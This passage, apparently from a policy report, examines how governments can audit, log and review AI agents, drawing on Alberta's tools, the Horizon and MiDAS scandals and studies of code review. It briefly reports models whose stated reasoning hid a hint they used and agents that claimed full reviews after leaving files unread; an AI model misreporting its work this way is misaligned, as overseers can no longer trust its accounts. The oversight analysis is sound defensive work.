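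Alberta has published 21 technical papers, the Velocity White Papers, along with code that other governments can reuse. *The Practical Guide for an AI Revolution in Canadian Government* (Cioran, 2026) cites one called *Measuring Failure and Success*, which is a likely place to find figures on defects. Alford tells staff that new papers must describe something they have done, in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The existing papers mix working methods with ambitions. They also cover the merging of hundreds of applications and what Alford calls a "moonshot", a government in which the public's AI agents deal with the government's own agents.

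Cioran, Info-Tech's managing partner for the Canadian public sector, read the papers before publication and considers them a practical model for other governments. His article is not an independent audit, because Info-Tech advises governments on technology and Alberta's announcement quotes him praising the papers. He usefully points out that building a hundred new applications quickly has little value if the organisation cannot adopt, govern and trust them.

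The Auditor General of Alberta examined another part of the technology ministry's work, the accounts people use to log in to about 70 online government services. The auditors found that not all of the processes for managing users and providing secure access were effective. Their report doesn't show whether agent-written code is reliable, but an audit of PRISM could use similar methods by comparing a sample of property records, access rights and software changes with what the ministry says happened.

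### A second agent that repeats the analysis

Alberta has also developed a way for one agent to check another, which the ministry uses to analyse public spending (Glubish, 2026, *Alberta Built Open-Source AI Tools to Help Canadians Follow Public Money*). A main agent divides a question into smaller tasks for specialised agents, which query the data and draft an answer. A separate agent then repeats the analysis from the beginning. The answer is released if the two results agree, and a person reviews them if they don't.

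Ordinary programs also check the arithmetic, such as whether the parts of a charity's reported spending add up to its total. The agents wrote these programs after studying sample filings.

Glubish writes that the second agent makes confident but wrong answers rare and easy to catch. He doesn't report how often the agents disagreed or how often both were wrong.

An agent with a 5% error rate gets 50 of 1,000 questions wrong. If a second agent repeats 2% of those errors, only one goes undetected. If it repeats 60%, because both agents use the same model or the same misleading description, 30 go undetected. The benefit depends much more on how different the agents' errors are likely to be than on the number of agents.

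One of Alberta's own findings shows how they could fail together. The Canadian government's grants file usually records each amendment to an agreement as a new row containing the new total. If officials raise a grant from C$1 million to C$1.2 million, the file has two rows that add up to C$2.2 million. Adding every row in the real file gives C$921.6 billion, while counting only the latest row for each agreement gives C$775.8 billion, which Glubish considers correct.

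Two agents that don't know this convention could both add every row, agree on C$921.6 billion and release the answer. Even the better method needs care, because about 5% of the amendments follow other conventions and some have negative values. A negative value in the latest row may be an adjustment rather than the value of the whole grant.

In another example, the charity FINCA Canada reported expenditure of more than C$222 billion in its 2023 filing, but revenue of only about C$1.8 million. The parts of the expenditure added up to the total, so the filing passed the arithmetic check, and it would have passed again if a second agent had repeated the addition. A separate check for implausible values caught the error.

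Alberta used these tools to prepare for a hackathon in Ottawa in April 2026, where 72 teams searched public data for patterns worth investigating. The Logic, a Canadian news organisation, reported at the time that nobody had verified the findings. Alberta has since published its code and methods, so outsiders can repeat the work.

Glubish describes the second-agent check for spending data, but an agency could adapt it for integration code. Two agents could each write the link between the population register and the benefits system, run their programs on old files and send every difference in the results to a programmer. If both worked from the same manual, they would probably both miss the exception for live-in carers. It would be better to give one agent the manual and the other the clerks' past entries, so that a gap in one source could show up as a difference in the results.

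One of the leading hackathon teams, a start-up called Taskd, used AI only to read the messy records once and map the relationships between charities, contractors and the people on bodies that award funding. The system then answered questions by following the map step by step, without AI. The map could still contain mistakes from that first reading, but a person could retrace every finding by hand.

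## Records that let an auditor reconstruct what happened

A person can retrace a result only if the agency has kept records of how it was produced. A system is auditable if it has an audit trail, a set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct who or what acted, what they did, which data they used and who approved it.

Transparency means that people can see how a system works, for example by reading its published code. The benefits agency could publish the code for the heating supplement and still delete the register's nightly files after a week. Anyone could then read the rule, but an auditor could not find out why Anna Mueller's payment stopped in March. An agency can also keep complete records and show them only to auditors, which makes it auditable but not transparent.

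An explanation gives the person affected a reason they can understand, such as "the register lists two adults at your address". The explanation can be clear but wrong, so an auditor needs the records to check it.

### What the agency has to keep

In build-time use, the audit trail covers how the agent wrote the program:

| Record | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the agent | Whether anyone asked for the rule that the code applies |
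| Model version and settings | Which other programs may contain the same mistake |
| Documents the agent read, with their editions | Whether it used an outdated manual or never opened the 1994 memo |
| Every change to the code | When the faulty line appeared |
| Tests and results, including failures | Whether anyone tested the kind of case that went wrong |
| Approver and approved version | Whether a person reviewed the program now in service |

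Programmers already keep much of this in version control, software that stores every past version of a file with its author and date. The instructions and the list of documents are most likely to be missing. The agency also has to record which version ran each night, or an auditor cannot connect the code to a particular payment.

At run time, the agency depends on a log of each action. Suppose an agent now updates the number of adults at each address, a figure that clerks used to type. When a carer moves in with Anna Mueller, the log might contain this invented entry:

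```
entry:          88213
time:           2026-11-12 10:42:07
agent:          household-agent-03, model version 2026-10-01
acting for:     Benefits Office, case team 4
permission:     change "adults at address"
data read:      register, person 4471902, record version 18
                policy manual, section 12.3, July 2026 edition
action:         update "adults at address"
before:         1
after:          2
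result:         accepted, benefits system receipt 70915
approved by:    nobody (approval not required)
stated reason:  "The register lists two adults at this address."
consequence:    heating supplement stops on 2026-12-01
previous entry: 88212, fingerprint 9f3c61...
```

From the records, an auditor can see that the agent read the manual but not the memo about live-in carers, and that nobody approved a change that stopped a payment. The auditor can then search for every other case in which the agent relied on section 12.3. The records need to include failed attempts too, because without them nobody could tell why Tomas received two moving grants.

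The last line makes tampering easier to detect. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from text, and changing one character almost always produces a different code. If each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it, an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. Somebody who controls the whole log can still hide a change by recalculating every later fingerprint, so the agency should regularly deposit the latest one with an outside body.

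Most agencies may not be ready to keep such records. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six agencies and found that few of the agencies had rules on logging for AI. Officials usually sought approval when a project began or changed, and supervision largely stopped once they had it. The sample is small. All six officials had also taken an AI course that Schmitz coordinated, so agencies with less interest in AI may be even less prepared. Schmitz and colleagues also warn that an agency cannot observe a whole process that runs partly on paper and partly through old systems. In the heating example, even a complete log of the agent's actions would omit a clerk's phone call to the carer.

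### Repeating a result

An auditor who reruns an unchanged program can rely on getting the old result only if all the inputs are the same. If the auditor runs the heating supplement's code a year later, it will use the person's age and the number of adults at the address on the day of the rerun. The agency therefore has to save the data the register originally returned and let the auditor set the date. The auditor can then also change one value, such as the number of adults, and see whether the payment is restored.

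An agent may not repeat a live decision even when given identical inputs. The model usually chooses each word partly at random, and small rounding differences on the provider's machines can change the answer even when the agency turns that randomness off. The provider may also have changed or withdrawn the model since then.

An auditor can establish from a log what the agent did, but rerunning the agent gives only weak evidence of why. Suppose an agent mishandles a certain kind of case one time in 20. Ten reruns of such a case have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of all coming out right, so ten correct answers would not show that the original decision was correct. The auditor will usually learn more from a saved copy of what the agent read.

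### Stated reasoning as an official reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an agency files that text as the reason for a decision, the record may be inaccurate. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers slipped a hint about the answer into a question. When models changed their answers to match the hint, their written reasoning usually did not mention it. Newer models may do better, but Smyth and colleagues found more recently that agents often claimed a full review after leaving files unread, which is a similar reason for caution.

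One could argue that the model's inner workings don't matter if the stated reason is true and legally sufficient. If two adults live at an address and that makes the household ineligible for the supplement by law, the refusal is correct whatever led the agent to it. Human officials also give reasons that may not be why they made the decision.

This reply works for a simple rule that someone can check against the facts. It is weaker when the agent must judge, for instance, whether a claimant's excuse for a late form is reasonable. If a foreign surname influenced the answer, the written reason could still look acceptable in every case. To detect that influence, the agency would have to give the agent pairs of cases that differ only in the surname and compare the results.

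The agency can keep the agent's stated reasoning as a clue for investigators, but it should base the official reason for a decision on a rule and on facts that a person or an ordinary program has confirmed. This is easier when the agency uses the agent at build time, because the code that ran determined the result. An auditor can work out what a line of code did to a payment without knowing why the agent wrote it.

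### The Post Office's Horizon system

The UK Post Office relied for years on records that the people it accused could not examine. From 1999, its branches used Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. The system made it appear that money was missing from branches, and around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, according to Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*. Some went to prison and others lost their savings. By the end of September 2026, the government had paid more than £1.7 billion in compensation to 14,000 people.

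In December 2019 the High Court found that Horizon contained faults that could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change those accounts remotely without the knowledge of the subpostmasters, the self-employed branch operators. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems properly. Fujitsu's European head, Paul Patterson, told the public inquiry in 2024 that it was shameful that witness statements had left out known faults. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported that the inquiry was still running in June 2026.

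The remote changes show why a log has to identify whoever acted. If it attributes every change in a branch's accounts to the branch, an engineer's correction looks like the subpostmaster's own entry. Similarly, if an agent works through a caseworker's account, an auditor cannot tell the agent's changes from the caseworker's.

Subpostmasters also lacked the means to find the faults. They could point to the shortfalls on their screens, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence about the cause, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* explains. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* adds that high costs and a lack of technical knowledge among both defendants and judges were obstacles.

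Records can also disappear before anyone needs them. Some Post Office branches used Capture, a system that preceded Horizon, between 1992 and 2000. The campaigner Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised problems with it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Campaigners and former users pieced together how it had worked. A 2024 report by the advisory firm Kroll found that Capture was also likely to have been faulty. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

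### The presumption that computers work correctly

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who wanted to use a statement in a computer-produced document to prove that the computer had been operating properly, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*.

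Suppose prosecutors accuse Anna Mueller of fraud because her benefits file lists one adult at her address and the register lists two. Under the presumption, she must produce some evidence that the file is unreliable. Her best evidence would be the 1994 memo and a record of the clerk who typed "1". If these still exist, the agency holds them.

In January 2025, the ministry asked for views on changing the presumption. It was concerned that cases could slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device worked, since digital evidence now includes ordinary text messages. It suggested that the law might treat messages differently from evidence that software generates. The ministry also blamed the Horizon convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a new presumption would not prevent. That is fair, but the presumption made those failures more damaging, because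 the Post Office did not first have to show that Horizon was reliable.

The ministry's page for *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) still listed no government response in December 2025. On March 10, 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment in the House of Lords that would have abolished the presumption. Under it, courts could have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Courts could therefore have admitted undisputed text messages without extra work.

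Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who supported it, said he had the impression that the minister meant to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He also asked for changes to the civil rules, which would matter for disputes over debts. Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest an error without proper access to the system that made it.

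The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee signed other amendments at its June meeting but had no item on computer evidence (*Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, 2026). The presumption still seems to apply. In the United States, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised a proposed rule on machine-generated evidence in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it yet (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

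Prosecutors in England and Wales have a duty to disclose to the defence any material from the investigation that might reasonably undermine the prosecution's case or help the defendant, as the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) explains. Anna could get the log of changes to her file under this duty, but only if the agency kept one.

### Software robots at a US agency

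The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, had 119 software robots in service in December 2022. They used robotic process automation to copy data, fill in forms and send emails. GSA's security policy required close monitoring, but its Office of Inspector General found that much of it never happened (*GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program*, 2024).

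The policy called for a system that would raise an alert if a robot read, wrote or moved more data than it was allowed to, but GSA never built one. The staff who ran the robots were supposed to review the activity logs every week, but they had not been given access to them. GSA did not complete the required annual reviews either.

Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA published a new policy that included none of the three checks.

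The auditors also examined the security plans of 16 systems that robots used. None of the plans described the robots' access as the policy required, seven did not mention robots at all, and ten failed to list and authorise the robots' accounts. GSA responded by changing the requirement to update the plans into a suggestion, but later agreed to restore the requirement.

GSA also took longer than the 14 days its access policy allowed to remove access for 55 of the 56 staff assigned to run 24 robots it had since retired. Seven people kept access for almost ten months to a retired robot that had handled sensitive personal information. Managers had requested removals informally, and for three people they could not produce documents confirming that access had ended.

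The auditors did not report that any robot had damaged records. GSA replied that its controls made it technically impossible for a robot to delete thousands of records by mistake before anyone noticed, but it agreed with all seven recommendations. In April 2026, the GSA Office of Inspector General still listed four as open, including those on assessing the monitoring and on enforcing the policy.

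An agency with AI agents would have a harder time reviewing logs than GSA did. A robot that follows a set procedure should do much the same thing every day, so unusual activity is relatively easy to define, but an agent may have good reasons to open different files for each case. If staff can't find the time to review a robot's log, they are unlikely to read a much longer one from an agent. The agency could have ordinary software search the log for specific events, such as a change to a field outside the agent's permission, and send only those to a person.

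### Agent identity and privacy

Standards for identifying agents are still at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed a project on how organisations can identify AI agents, control what they may do and link their actions to whoever authorised them. Ordinary user accounts are poorly suited to this when one agent passes work to another. If a caseworker asks an agent to process a change of address, and that agent asks a second agent to update the benefits record, the log should name all three so that an auditor can see who started the work and which agents carried it out.

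Each agent therefore needs its own account, with an end date and a named person responsible for it. GSA's experience suggests that the agency should also regularly check its list of accounts against those that still work.

A full log can threaten privacy. If an agent reads Anna Mueller's medical letter to confirm that she has a carer, and the log stores everything the agent read, the agency has a second copy of the letter. More people may have access to the log than to the original file, and the copy may remain after the agency deletes the original.

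The log could instead hold a reference to the letter and its fingerprint. An auditor with permission can open the original and confirm that nobody has changed it. This fails if the agency has deleted the letter, because a fingerprint cannot restore the text.

Fingerprints also protect short values poorly. A century has only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so anyone with a computer can calculate each one's fingerprint and find the match almost immediately. The agency can prevent this by mixing a secret key into the calculation and storing the key separately from the log.

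It is harder to decide how long to keep the records. Deleting them after a year limits the harm from a leak, but in 2026 subpostmasters were still contesting accounts from the 1990s. For the normal appeal period, an agency could keep the full text of what an agent read. It could keep the action, the old and new values, and the program version for much longer. As soon as someone disputes a decision, the agency would have to suspend deletion of that person's records and those of everyone else affected by the same rule, because most of the others will not yet know that anything is wrong.

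## Human review of agents' code and actions

Human review means that a person examines an agent's code or action and has the power, time and information to reject it. An agency that promises to keep "a human in the loop" may provide much less, such as a clerk who clicks "approve" a thousand times a night. It can place a review at four points:

| Kind of review | Example from the heating supplement | Main limit |
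|---|---|---|
| Approval before an action | A clerk confirms each payment that the agent wants to stop | Every case waits for a person |
| Supervision while the agent runs | An operator watches how many payments stop and can disable the agent | The operator sees unusual totals but few individual mistakes |
| Sampling afterwards | Staff check 200 of last week's decisions | Some people have already lost money |
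| Review on appeal | Anna Mueller objects, and an official looks at her case again | She has to notice the mistake and object in time |

At build time, a single approval covers every later run of the program, and so does any mistake the reviewer misses.

### What a reviewer needs

Time is the easiest requirement to calculate. If a programmer can carefully read 400 lines of unfamiliar code an hour, a change of 20,000 lines takes 50 hours to read, more than a working week, although an agent might write it in an afternoon. Three programmers who can each spare ten hours a week can read 12,000 lines a week. If the agent writes 20,000 lines a week, they must either leave 8,000 unread or read about 667 lines an hour.

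A reviewer who reads only the new code can't see what is missing from it. Almost all the failures in the shopping-centre migration were omissions. To find them, a reviewer would have to compare the new code with about 36,000 lines of old code, which would take 90 hours to read at 400 lines an hour.

Reviewers also need expertise. Daniel Kim, a former head of California's Department of General Services, recalls that a new benefits system in Sacramento County issued an $84 million payment to a foster care provider, which staff stopped before it was mailed. Anyone can see that this amount is wrong, but only someone who knows the rule about live-in carers would question a payment that is €40 too low. In *I've Been Skeptical of Government IT Development. Agentic AI Is Changing That*, Kim is optimistic about agents but warns that most state IT departments aren't ready and could generate code faster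 than their staff can review, test or understand it.

Experts may not read everything either. An engineer at Microsoft describes showing a customer's COBOL specialists an agent's 2,500-word account of one program module. They scanned the first 10 to 20 lines, which correctly described the layout of the records, and said it looked good. But the parts that are easy to check are usually easy for the model too, so a correct opening is weak evidence that the rest is correct.

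The reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the agent. A clerk who sees only "the register lists two adults at this address" will agree that the supplement should stop, but might disagree if they could also open the carer's file or phone Anna.

Reviewers need the authority to refuse approval without being penalized. If approving takes one click, but refusing requires a written justification and a manager's signature and leads to a missed target, most people will approve doubtful cases.

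### How well people find faults in AI-written code

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and their colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a result, for example that a list is sorted and has no duplicates. Some researchers hope that people can check a few assertions instead of reading a whole program. Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

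The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, which is about chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Plain-language explanations didn't help overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation did.

At these rates, review would be a weak filter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 assertions are wrong. The programmers would accept 666 of the correct ones and 51 of the wrong ones, so 7% of what they accept would be wrong, down from 10% before review. They would also reject 234 correct assertions. Programmers who know the system and can run the code should do better. The study's assertions came from old models, but newer models may make review harder because their remaining mistakes are likely to be less obvious.

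*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues can examine before they enter the program) as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
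|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, after allowing for their size. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes. This is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and are a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. An agency with old software may also see a smaller increase in new code, because the increase in output was large in repositories created since 2022 and small, possibly zero, in older ones.

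*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports similar findings from Faros AI, a software analytics supplier. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91%, the average size of a change by 154% and the number of bugs by 9%. The number of bugs therefore grew much more slowly than the amount of code, although the count includes only discovered bugs.

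Even a count of human reviews can overstate how much people check agents' code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had submitted to popular open-source projects and found that 61% had no review. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 8% of the reviewed agent pull requests had only human reviewers, compared with 25% of the reviewed human ones. The gap narrows to 42% against 47% when counting every pull request that at least one person reviewed. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with less than 2% of those on people's pull requests.

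### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's experience, which predates AI agents, shows how little some human involvement can achieve. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect benefit fraud. The system applied fixed rules, or "logic trees", that the agency had supplied. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

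When an employer's wage report didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 or 14 days, the rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person wrote that the mistake was unintentional. Patti Jo Cahoo, who says she never saw the questionnaire on her online account, received a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty.

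The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| How the agency first handled the case | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

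The better-known error rate of 93%, which the Associated Press (2017) reported, comes from an earlier review of 22,427 of the automated cases.

The comparison doesn't establish that investigators halved the error rate, because cases weren't assigned to the two groups at random and the investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence. Review in the second group also included contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), so any benefit may have come from the extra information. In most reversed cases, people had received money to which they weren't entitled but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal did not always mean that the whole accusation was baseless.

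The comparison does show that referring a case to a person was not enough. The agency reversed about 9,900 findings from the group with investigators. An interim report, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), suggests why. In 72% of the reversals in cases involving staff, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged them over a year. Court records show that staff could make fraud findings themselves but used the same logic trees as the software. Because they applied the same rules, they had little chance of correcting a faulty one.

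"Staff involvement" could also be minimal. Employees opened both fraud cases against another claimant, Khadija Cole, but the program then moved each one from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds. One notice listed her earnings as exactly $733.45 every week for almost three months, an obvious sign of averaging that a person might have questioned.

A consulting company, CSG Government Solutions, had advised against relying purely on automated decisions. It suggested that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner review it. An examiner who disagreed would need a manager's approval, but the company mentioned no such step for one who agreed. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Even if Michigan had adopted this form of review, examiners would have had good reason to accept the computer's recommendations.

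### The argument that oversight rules protect bad systems

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, makes a more general objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed 40 policies and argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies can legitimise faulty algorithms. An agency can adopt software it could not otherwise defend by promising that an official will check the results, and can then blame the official when something goes wrong. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green's more recent observation that overseers often have a tight schedule and many cases to review.

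In the Michigan lawsuit, for example, the two companies that had worked on MiDAS argued that human examiners had decided most of the claimants' cases, so the claimants could not complain about automated decisions. The judge rejected this argument because the logic trees had determined the results no matter who applied them.

Experiments on officials give more mixed results. In studies published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave Dutch participants, including civil servants, advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more readily. This counts against the idea that officials are especially inclined to trust computers. But an official who trusts both sources equally can still miss errors in both, and a real caseworker gets far more advice from the software than from any expert.

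Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public scrutiny. His argument applies most directly to officials who judge individual cases. Reviewers of agent-written code have some advantages over those officials, because reviewers can run the program on old cases, change one value at a time and spend a week on a single rule. Kaufman and Murali's results suggest that reviewers shouldn't rely only on reading the code.

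### Using reviewers' time better

An agency can concentrate review where a mistake would do most harm. It might require approval for every change that stops a payment or creates a debt, but check only a sample of changes to the format of a phone number. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes a simple model that could help sort changes by predicting review effort from features such as the size of a change and the types of file it affects. If reviewers examined the 20% of changes that the model ranked highest, they would see 69% of those that turn out to need the most effort. But effort is a poor guide to danger, because a one-line change to the century rule can look easy to review and still stop hundreds of pensions.

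Independent tests reduce the time reviewers spend reading. Reviewers also work better when the agency asks them for something more specific than an opinion. The Microsoft engineer recommends giving an expert a list of the rules the agent has extracted and having the expert confirm or correct each one. This takes about as long as reading the full document, but it gives the agency a correction rate. If the expert corrects six of 40 rules in one module, the agency knows it shouldn't trust the other modules yet.

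A second model can check far more code than any person, and giving it more computation seems to help. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), three Claude 5.5 models reviewed plausible but wrong changes to Django, a widely used web framework, and accepted fewer at high effort than at low effort. A second pass may also help, but the evidence is thin. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, Kwon (2026) ran review systems three times on each of eight cases with planted defects. One two-pass system found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, while a single-pass system found it in 14 of 24. The difference was no longer statistically significant once Kwon accounted for the tendency of runs on the same case to succeed or fail together.

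Repeated runs fail together because the model makes the same assumptions each time. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI reviewers looked for a single planted bug in each of several functions. Their success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending mainly on how much specialist knowledge it took to find the bug. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five runs, the reviewing model raised a different issue, whether the data were in order, and judged the function correct. The range was just as wide with four reviewers built on models from three companies, so using a reviewing model from another supplier doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Models may also be too lenient with AI-written code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that they were more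 likely to overrate it than human-written code.

A checker is less likely to catch an agent's mistake when both rely on the same faulty source. Suppose an agent's code contains 100 errors, of which 60 are slips, such as a missing check, and 40 come from an outdated manual. A second model that has read the same manual might catch 95% of the slips but only 10% of the errors from the manual. It would miss 3 slips and 36 manual errors, and so catch 61% overall. An agency that had tested it only on slips would expect 95%. Alberta's second agent has the same problem, as did Michigan's examiners. The remedy is to give the checker, human or machine, a different source, such as the statute or past decisions.

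Using a second model to review code does not always save people work, because someone has to read its suggestions before rejecting them. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people.

An agency can find out how good its reviewers are by planting errors. Suppose it puts 50 known mistakes into test copies of programs, and the reviewers find 35 of them, or 70%. If they also find 14 genuine errors in the same code, an estimate of the total number of genuine errors is

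14 / 0.70 = 20

so about six remain. With only 50 planted mistakes, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%, which would put the number remaining between about 3 and 11. This is still much more than most agencies know about their own reviews.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes giving students AI-written code with planted bugs, most of which were small local changes, such as a different operator or number. Such errors are easy to plant, but an agency that replaces old systems should also remove whole rules from the test code, because agents often leave rules out. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which programs contain planted errors. Managers should use the results to adjust workloads and training. If they punish low scores, reviewers may reject everything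 that looks unfamiliar. The agency must also ensure that no planted error reaches a live system.

### When review costs more than it prevents

Besides asking when human review becomes an unnecessary overhead, Ilves and colleagues ask whether agencies should sometimes have to justify insisting on it. A rough answer is that reviewing a case is worthwhile if

*e* × *d* × *H* > *C*

where *e* is the share of cases the agent gets wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, *H* the harm that catching one prevents and *C* the cost of reviewing one case. Suppose a review costs €8. If the agent makes one error in 1,000 when it reformats phone numbers, each error does €50 of harm and reviewers catch 80% of them, a review prevents an average of four cents of harm. Ilves and colleagues are right that an agency should drop it, and perhaps check a small sample instead. If the agent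 stops 3% of pensions wrongly, at €1,500 of harm each, the same review prevents €36 and is clearly worth its cost.

Suppose the pension reviewers are overloaded and catch only 10% of the errors. The review prevents €4.50 of harm per case and costs €8, so it fails the test. But the agent's errors still cause an average of €40.50 of harm per case, and cancelling the review would raise this to €45. The agency has to give the reviewers more time and better information, or stop the agent from deciding these cases. An agency that looks only at the cost of review could easily mistake this situation for the one with the phone numbers. It needs to measure *d*, for instance with planted errors, before concluding that reviewers add nothing. It also has to put a price on harm that is only partly financial, such as a false accusation of fraud.

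Ilves and colleagues also ask whether the right to human review of one's case should be absolute, or should come with a longer wait or a fee to prevent overuse. In Michigan, too few people appealed. Only about 7% of the fraud cases from the MiDAS period went through an appeal, and the agency later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed. Many claimants learned of the accusation only after the deadline to appeal, and a fee would have deterred some of the few who objected in time.

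## Who is legally answerable for an agent's errors

An appeal can restore a payment without settling who was at fault. The agency, its official, its contractor and the model's supplier may all have contributed to the mistake, but they owe different duties to different people.

Suppose that, in the heating example, a contractor built the link to the population register that replaced the clerks' typing. The contractor used a coding agent that runs on an AI company's model, and an official at the benefits agency approved the code. Anna Mueller loses her supplement of €40 a month when a carer moves in with her. Assume that the 1994 memo about live-in carers was a valid reading of the law, so Mueller is still entitled to the money.

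### Four kinds of responsibility

The agency owes Anna the supplement, a reason for stopping it and a way to object. To get the payment back, she only has to show that she lives alone in the legal sense, not that anyone was careless. The agency may reply that the register correctly lists two adults and that both count under the manual. An appeal body can decide this legal dispute without looking at the code. If Anna also wants compensation for an unpaid electricity bill, she would have to prove fault in many legal systems, and the agency could answer that it had tested and reviewed the program.

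The official who approved the code normally answers to the agency, through discipline or an audit. The official may object that every test passed and that nobody mentioned a relevant memo. If the agency allowed only an afternoon to review 20,000 lines, the objection is fair, and the managers who set the workload should answer for the error. Canada's federal rules place the main duty on more senior officials. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program responsible unless the department's head names someone else. The Government of Alberta's *Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (2025) makes business areas accountable for all AI outputs and deputy heads accountable for AI use in their departments.

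Legal responsibility is harder to assign when the code links two agencies. The office that keeps a register can say that its data were right, and the benefits office that uses the data can say that it doesn't control the register. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed German officials, who often said that responsibility for projects across departments was already a problem. The researchers expect agents to make it worse.

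The contractor owes the agency whatever the contract requires, and usually owes Anna nothing directly. It has a strong defence here, because the agency supplied the manual, the code follows it and the agency accepted the result. The defence would be much weaker if the agency had supplied the memo and the agent had never opened it, because the contractor chose the tool and could have checked the log of opened files against the list of documents.

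The model supplier may have a contract only with the contractor. The supplier will probably have stated in its terms that output can be wrong and that the customer must check it. It can also argue that it sold a general tool and knew nothing about heating supplements. Product liability law is unlikely to help Anna. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss such as a missing payment.

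All of these defences could succeed in the same case. The agency would still owe Anna the supplement, but it might not be able to recover the cost of the mistake from anyone.

### The argument that a chatbot answers for itself

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal case, the airline tried to place responsibility on its chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

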